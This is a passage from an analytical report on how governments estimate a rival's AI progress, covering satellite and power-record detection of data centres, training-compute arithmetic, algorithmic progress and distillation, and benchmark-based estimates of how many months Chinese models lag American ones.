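In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that it recognised every sampled site above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so the perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret. The true miss rate could be as high as 26% if the classifier recognised ten sites out of ten, or up to 3% if it recognised a hundred out of a hundred. The sample also seems to have included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest size the classifier can recognise could be below 10 MW.

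A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why recognition becomes difficult below that size:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling outside | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
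| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | A large share of ordinary commercial buildings |

A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

They conclude that undisguised sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out. They acknowledge that the lower threshold rests on one open study, Clymer's, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also depends on the hardware, because analysts detect cooling and power, so more compute can fit below it as chips become more efficient. Ten megawatts would support about 11,000 H100-equivalents at Eagle Mountain's ratio of compute to power, but fewer than 5,000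 at Horinger's.

A Federation of American Scientists publication is more pessimistic about finding unknown sites. It suggests that even data centres of 50 to 100 MW and more may look too generic for an analyst to find without already knowing where they are. This is compatible with Clymer's result, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. For example, if a country has a million industrial buildings and a classifier wrongly flags one in a hundred, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to check.

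Electricity records offer a second way to search. Data centres draw power at a nearly constant rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A constant 10 MW load would be visible to the utility, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories have such loads too. So do cryptocurrency mines, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 of them in America, some as large as 500 MW. A foreign government can't order a rival's utilities to hand over their records, so it would need the utilities' cooperation, a leak or a spy. Still, power records may show unusual electricity use at a building that looks ordinary in satellite images.

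### Ways to hide a site

A state could build a data centre underground to hide it. It would still need to bring in power and get rid of heat, and sensors on the ground could pick up vibrations from fans and compressors. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country, and damping the vibrations could defeat them. They don't estimate how much building underground would add to the cost.

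Private power would keep a site out of utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly easy at any size, and it may attract less suspicion as more commercial data centres generate their own electricity. But it still leaves traces, such as the gas turbines visible in the aerial photographs of Colossus. Here too, no reliable cost figure is available. Private power can even save time for a developer facing a long wait for a grid connection.

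Placing a data centre among ordinary industry could make both the building and its electricity use less conspicuous. The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* describes Huawei's largest data centre, in Guizhou province, as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower, where a permanent hum hints at what is inside. Huawei does not conceal the site, but it shows that a building's shape may reveal little about its use. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as manufacturers pack more power into each rack. Hiding the cooling could therefore mean giving up the densest hardware, though nobody has published an estimate of how much performance this would lose.

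A developer could exploit the detection limit by splitting 100,000 H100-equivalents into a hundred sites of 1,000, each with cooling like a supermarket's. But chips working on the same training run must keep exchanging updates to the model, and links between cities are much slower than cables inside a hall, so the chips would waste time waiting. Newer training methods send less data, and Koopmanschap and Barten count them among the reasons compute limits will become harder to enforce, but they do not estimate the remaining slowdown. Some of the traffic that normally stays inside one building would also have to travel between sites, where an intelligence service might intercept it. The slowdown is much smaller for work that divides into separate jobs, such as answering users or running many copies of a finished model.

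A hundred sites also need a hundred sets of power connections, security and staff, so more people could give the project away, though each small site employs few people and attracts little notice. Hiding a cluster in any of these ways also requires chips that outsiders have lost track of. From the number of chips without known owners, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips.

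### What open maps show of China

Of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September 2026, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses the data, describes this as a limit on what open sources can verify. Epoch has since expanded the database to 99 sites, 15 of them in Texas.

The best-documented Chinese site is Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Its first building was running by June 2025 and two more by August 2026, according to Epoch AI, which expected a fourth to start in December. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch estimated 286 MW from the cooling at the four buildings and checked this against the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Epoch then reduced its estimate because only about 76% of the server racks in the area were reportedly in use. Xataka says the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips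 and 8,000 of the older 910B.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's largest data centre. They count Horinger among the largest data centres in China, but another mapped site is already bigger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents at a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, and projects 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027. Together the two sites have about 204,000 H100-equivalents, which is 11% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated were in China at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. Even with a third site, the public map probably covers a much smaller share of compute in China than the 46% it covers worldwide.

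A much fuller commercial map, described by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, shows more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a total capacity of over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data, so outsiders can't easily check it. They also report that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Some of that variation may come from different definitions of a data centre. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, cites 2023 counts of 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in China but only 60 "intelligent computing centres".

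The SemiAnalysis totals cover data centres of every kind, so they are a poor guide to AI capacity. They put China's total capacity at 43% of the US total, whereas Epoch's customs-based data put the AI compute China has added since 2022 at only about a seventh of the US amount.

Mapping data centres in China is harder partly because there are fewer documents. Everlyn and colleagues note that the largest tenant files no annual report with American regulators and that several large landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which removes one of the three visual clues. However, local officials sometimes publicise progress, and a local government announcement helped Epoch date Horinger's fourth building.

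Chinese analysts studying the United States can use permits, utility statements and company accounts as well as satellites. American developers also hide some of their plans. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes projects that developers put under the names of obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. This makes it harder to learn who is behind a project but does not hide the building.

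### What the chips are doing

Satellite images don't show whether the chips in a data centre are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Network traffic outside the building also reveals little, because the exchanges between chips that distinguish training stay on the site's internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia shows why analysts need other sources to tell what a site is used for. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there to run its models for users, and has no current plans to train models on them. An analyst who saw only the building might count it as training capacity. The building would also look the same if DeepSeek later used the chips for training.

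It can be as hard to tell who is using a data centre as what they are using it for. Epoch AI says only that the chips at the VNET campus possibly belong to ByteDance. Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* lists a second data centre under construction in Eagle Mountain, the Utah town with Meta's two buildings, and marks Meta's role there as speculative. Epoch AI also finds that data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of the power they could, so capacity overstates activity. To find out what a site is for, a government needs a source inside, intercepted messages or agreed access for inspectors.

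### How much notice construction gives

These images are useful for early warning mainly because data centres take time to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power, based on large American sites. At least part of that range was forecast, since Epoch expected five of the sites to pass 1 GW only during 2026. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the lower end at just over a year.

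One of those forecasts was probably too early. Epoch expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach 1 GW in May 2026, but its later listing gives 676 MW of IT power. Cooling and other equipment usually add 20% to 50%, which brings the total to about 0.8 to 1.0 GW. A date estimated from construction can therefore be wrong by months even where permits are public.

Smaller sites can be built faster. Everlyn and colleagues describe 100 MW being built in China in 12 months. Buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and Epoch estimates 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu. Press reports can give more warning. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says that accounts of DeepSeek's site, which may eventually reach about 1 GW, had been circulating since the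 summer of 2026, and that partial operation might begin in late 2027 or early 2028.

Analysts cannot use all of this time, because the features that identify a data centre appear late. The May 2024 image of Ajman showed fenced construction yards that could have been for almost anything. At Horinger, one building was structurally complete by February 2025 except for several cooling towers. Those were in place by March 2026, and Epoch judged the building operational that May. An analyst who waited for the full cooling system before estimating the building's power could have had as little as two months' notice.

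Replacing the chips in a finished hall gives even less notice, since the owner may not need to build anything. At Eagle Mountain's ratio of compute to power, the 170 MW at Horinger would support about 190,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. If the existing cooling could handle the new servers, the building might look the same from above.

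## From compute to capability

Once an analyst has found a data centre and estimated what chips it holds, they can estimate how large a training run the chips could perform, in FLOP, and then how capable a model that run would produce. The first estimate is mostly arithmetic with uncertain inputs, but the second depends on methods that the rival can keep secret.

### The size of the run

**Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time**

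Chips never run at peak speed for a whole training run, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% of peak as typical for large runs. It applies the formula to ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that took about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. With a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed 30% of peak, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

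A modern example is a cluster of 100,000 H100s, less than 4% of the stock that ChinaTalk estimated for China. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the cluster achieves 40% of that for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the result is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An outsider would know none of these inputs exactly. An estimate of a site's power from its cooling equipment can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, and so can an estimate of its number of chips. Peak speed doubles if the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that Chinese developers reach only 15% to 35% of peak speed when they train on H800s, which have slower memory and slower links than H100s. The range for time in the table is only an illustration.

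| Input | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 70,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 | 2 |
| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 |
| Share of peak | 15% | 40% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 | 2 |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | **5.4 × 10²⁵** | **3.1 × 10²⁶** | **1.5 × 10²⁷** | **27** |

The result varies by a factor of 27, although no input varies by more than a factor of 3.3. It reaches the high extreme only if all four inputs are above their central values, and the low extreme only if chips, share of peak and time are all below theirs. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to a factor of about 5.5, or roughly 1.2 to 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

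Even this assumes that the analyst knows a long training run took place at the site. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much the developer disclosed. When the developer gives full details, it expects to be within a factor of 3 of the truth. When it has to guess the hardware and the training time from secondhand reports, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4, it allows for an error of up to a factor of 31. In the example, that would mean a range from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

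Outsiders can use a better method once a model's weights are released. Training compute is approximately 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer to disclose the number of tokens, and they can make the estimate only after the model is released. When Epoch has little else to go on, it also estimates compute from test scores. Those estimates are useless for predicting capability because they are derived from it.

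### How much capability the compute buys

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Their results differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold fall each year. The 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or a two- to sixfold fall each year. They did not study later training or other techniques that improve a finished model.

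*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score. Separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute required an estimate of how much the score rises when a developer uses more compute and changes nothing else. Only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data for this. Their average implied that the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold a year, but the two oldest families implied 5 and 4 times, and the newest 20 times. The full range of estimates was 1 to 50 times. The analysis excluded models made by distillation.

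*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest amount of compute that had reached each score on an index of ten benchmarks. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. These figures include improvements in later training and any savings from distillation.

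The table applies these rates to the worked example. It shows how many H100s a developer would need a year later to match the original model in a 90-day run, and how long it would be before 10,000 were enough. A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that analysts can expect to recognise in satellite images if it is undisguised.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | H100s needed after a year | Time until 10,000 suffice |
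|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 33,000 | 25 months |
| Capability score, central | 6× | 17,000 | 15 months |
| Capability score, range | 1–50× | 100,000–2,000 | Never to 7 months |
| Catching up, median | 16× | 6,300 | 10 months |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60× | 1,700 | 7 months |

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that falling compute needs will eventually let developers train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. The table suggests this could happen months to years after the first such model. The catch-up rates apply only to capabilities that already exist, so they cannot be used to predict when a rival will take the lead.

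The highest figures are the least reliable. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and some rested on two or three models. A commenter argued that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. The author accepted that tuning was an important limitation. He forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

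Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of the annual gain, which range from 1.1 to 300 times. Its author, who worked on some of them, guesses 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He thinks better training data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do. He also concedes that one of his papers wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which could make its growth rate as much as nine times too high. That assumption is especially unhelpful for judging a particular rival, because the analyst wants to know how good that rival's methods are.

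### Distillation

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute a developer needs. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which retained 97% of a larger model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. In the worked example, 3% of the compute would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3,000 H100s running for 90 days. DistilBERT was a small model built for narrower tasks, so this saving may not carry over to frontier models.

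American developers accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, summarised the accusations for Congress on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. OpenAI told a House committee in February that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract capabilities from its models. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax. Google and xAI have made similar accusations.

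On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory was more detailed than earlier American accusations, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. It described companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

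China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, arguing that American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offered no evidence.

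The Global Times has a point that outsiders can check little of the evidence. Anthropic's counts come from its own logs, and only Anthropic can explain how it linked accounts to MiniMax. Some Chinese models' outputs have identified them as American models, but that could result from training on AI-written text from the web. Denain and Wu give this kind of evidence little weight when they discuss Z.ai's GLM-5, whose outputs often identify it as Claude. The ministry argues that distillation is common practice, but that does not show that these companies didn't do it or that they followed the American companies' terms of use.

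It is even harder to tell how much distillation helped. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, a figure made up for illustration, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions used in pre-training. But a small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable in later training. Mahmood argues that distillation is the natural explanation for why Chinese models trail American ones by such a steady interval, though he concedes that its effect is hard to estimate. A steady lag could equally come from followers reading published research, hiring people who know the methods, or learning from a release that something is possible.

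The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drew a stronger conclusion. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said. That would follow only if Chinese developers added nothing of their own. An analyst who relied on Bessent's claim could miss a rival that used distillation to catch up with little compute and then used its own to go further.

### How developers divide their compute

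In the worked example, one training run used the whole cluster. In practice, developers also use chips to run experiments, produce training data and serve users. Denain and Wu could estimate the split for two Chinese developers because both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending.

| Developer | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
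|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares leave out serving users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the owner of 100,000 H100s also used half its compute to serve users and a tenth of the rest for the final run, that run would get about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, a fifth of the figure in the worked example. The calculation treats shares of spending as shares of FLOP, although experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

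Followers may give more of their compute to the final training run, since they can skip experiments the leaders have already done. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% when its video models are excluded, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards, complicates the formula further. The model writes out its attempts, so the chips run more like they do when the model answers users. Denain and Wu assume that the chips reach at most 20% of their peak performance in this stage. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it.

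Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5, the later model, had the smaller final training run, even though OpenAI's yearly spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, about as much as the frontier normally gains in a year. An analyst who ranked the two models by their final runs would have put them in the wrong order, whereas total spending rose along with capability.

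Chinese analysts face the same difficulty with American companies. Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds it unclear whether their frontier developers use even half of that.

### What a compute estimate can support

Despite these breaks, compute remains a good guide to who leads. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Over that period, the compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without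 better access to compute.

Below the frontier, compute predicts much less. It explains only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Even among models from the same developer, those near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. The data end before GPT-5, and Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and tokens, which misses most reinforcement learning, so their result may be weaker for current models.

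Better methods may themselves depend on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If such gains keep growing with scale, a country with few chips benefits less from the same idea. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

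A compute estimate can set an upper bound on the size of a training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, even running nonstop at full 8-bit speed, could not exceed 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. This bound does not cap the model's capability, since better methods or distillation could make up for a smaller run.

Compute estimates can also rank developers when the ranges are far enough apart. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI at 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind at 1.01 to 2.55 million, so either could have had more. SpaceXAI's range of 551,000 to 700,000 was clearly below both. Trends are more reliable than single figures because an error that stays the same every year cancels out. An analyst who always assumes 40% of peak when the true figure is 30% will still get the growth rate right.

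Compute estimates are too imprecise to predict when a rival will reach a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the 5.5-fold range in the worked example equals about a year of growth, and the 27-fold range about two years. Uncertainty about methods adds to both. In the invented warning example, even a two-month error was too large.

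## Testing the rival's models

Testing a model measures its capability directly, so analysts don't have to guess how well the developer used its compute. They give the rival's model the same tasks as their own country's models and compare the scores. Few people know what a difference of eight points on an index means in practice, so analysts usually convert the difference into a capability lag in months.

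### Calculating a lag

Analysts calculate the lag by scoring the Chinese model, finding the first American model to reach that score, and counting the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scores 145.3. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o3, at 146.8. Customers' programs could query o3 from 16 April 2025, so Qwen lagged it by 3.3 months. The lag is 7.1 months if counted from 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, assuming the announced version was as good as the one that went on sale.

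The score is also uncertain. Epoch's range for the Qwen model is 141.9 to 148.4. xAI's Grok 4, released 16 days earlier, scored 147.4, which is below the top of that range, so the true lag could have been zero.

There is also a shortcut that needs no search for a matching American model:

**Lag in months = 12 × index points behind ÷ index points the frontier gains per year**

If the best Chinese model is 8 points behind and the frontier rises 14 points a year, the lag is about 7 months. An error of 3 points in either direction would change the lag to about 4 or 9 months. If the frontier rose only 10 points a year, the same 8-point gap would mean a lag of almost 10 months.

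The shortcut assumes steady progress, but the public frontier jumps when a developer releases a better model. On 6 August 2025 the Qwen model was 2.2 points behind Grok 4, which the shortcut converts to a lag of just under two months. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150, and the shortcut then gave a lag of four months.

Scores can also change between editions of an index. Epoch AI puts the gap between o3 and GPT-5 at around 7 points in its comparison of open-weight and closed models, but at 3.2 points in its data on Chinese models. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about three months of progress.

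A lag of seven months means that China now has what the United States had seven months ago. Even if that figure is exact, China could take more or less than seven months to reach today's American level, depending on how fast it advances from here.

### The American government's tests

CAISI is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. NIST says the centre tests Chinese models because Trump's AI Action Plan told it to evaluate them and publish the results. The testing began with DeepSeek in September 2025.

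In December CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It judged the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but did not say how many months it lagged. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, it scored 89.3%, almost the same as GPT-5's 89.8%, so someone who looked only at that test would have concluded that China had caught up.

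A lag in months came with DeepSeek V4 Pro, in results published on 1 May. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined them using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the students:

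**Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))**

Success on a hard task therefore raises a model's estimated capability more than success on an easy one. CAISI reports capability on a scale where each 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The closest American match to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

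DeepSeek's own tests were much more favorable to V4, placing it level with American models that were about two months old. The results differ mainly because the two sets of tests contain different tasks. V4 scored 96% to 97% on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on each. But on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI built PortBench and has never published its tasks, so no developer can have trained on them.

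Secrecy also prevents DeepSeek from rerunning PortBench to check its score, and CAISI, as a government centre, may have an interest in finding that its own country leads. To guard against bias, CAISI committed to its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results, gave the models equal budgets, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. These steps make deliberate selection unlikely, but they don't settle which tasks belong in the set or how much each should count.

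That choice can move the lag by months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both, yet CAISI matched them to American models released four months apart. Part of the reason may be that the July results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning. In the May results for DeepSeek V4, that domain counted for a fifth of the total, and DeepSeek V4 scored 46% on it against GPT-5.5's 79%. GLM-5.2 also did better on the eighth benchmark, a cyber test, scoring 39% against DeepSeek V4's 32%.

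On cyber tasks, which worry defenders most, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. That put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber, compared with six months overall.

### A quick test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it soon looked like proof that the gap had closed. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, where users vote on which answer they prefer, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

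A week later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test that covered only cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not run code of its choice on a target, the most serious kind of exploit, in any of 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. TechInformed points out that the later steps are harder, so K3 was further from finishing than "17 of 32" suggests. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an attacker who is lucky or tries repeatedly can do better than the average.

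K3's parameters were not yet available for download, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selective set of tests. They estimated K3's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark and gave the estimate a wider margin of error than any other model's. They did not convert the result into months.

These tests also show how long assessment takes. Results came out 36 days after release for Kimi K2 Thinking, 22 days for GLM-5.2 and 7 days for Kimi K3, but the fastest assessment was also the least thorough. A CNAS report, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. It estimates that China lags by 3 to 12 months. At the pace of these three tests, a 72-hour assessment would have to rest on very few benchmarks and be followed by a fuller one.

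Even the slower schedule is in doubt now that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that officials had blocked the centre's assessments. He also noted that it had lost two directors since April, one of them after four days.

### Why the published lags differ

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI gives an average lag of only 3 months for open-weight models, but that figure does not measure China's lag, because the open-weight group includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and leaves out Chinese models that are not open.

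More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, with closed models. The best closed models had reached GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's index of cyber tasks 6 to 7 months earlier.

Some comparisons measure the lead in benchmark scores instead of months. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* explains that the figure compares scores on one benchmark collection, LiveBench, where Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. But five models ranked above DeepSeek's, and only three of the top 15 were Chinese.

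By late November the gap looked much larger on another measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 28% lower. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so some of the change came from the index rather than the models. The article's estimate that the lag could reach nine months is a journalist's projection of what tighter controls on chips and distillation might do. The article also describes the 6-to-7-month cyber gap as a gap in overall intelligence, which goes beyond what Barry measured.

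| Source | Date | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Undated | Open-weight models and all models | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and cyber | About 6 and 4 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber | Well behind, no figure in months |
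| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| The Straits Times | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis | 47 against 65 |

The estimates differ less than they first appear to. Most estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones fall between four and eight months. The smallest gaps come from tests that developers chose themselves, or from tests on which many models score close together. Chinese models do worst on private tests and on long tasks they must carry out on their own, which are also the hardest to prepare a model for.

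No single set of tests can measure the gap for long. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so applying one set to all models is a mistake. Old tests become too easy to separate the leading models, while new ones are too hard for earlier models. Analysts have to keep replacing the tests, and each replacement can change the measured lag.

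### Why a test gives only a minimum

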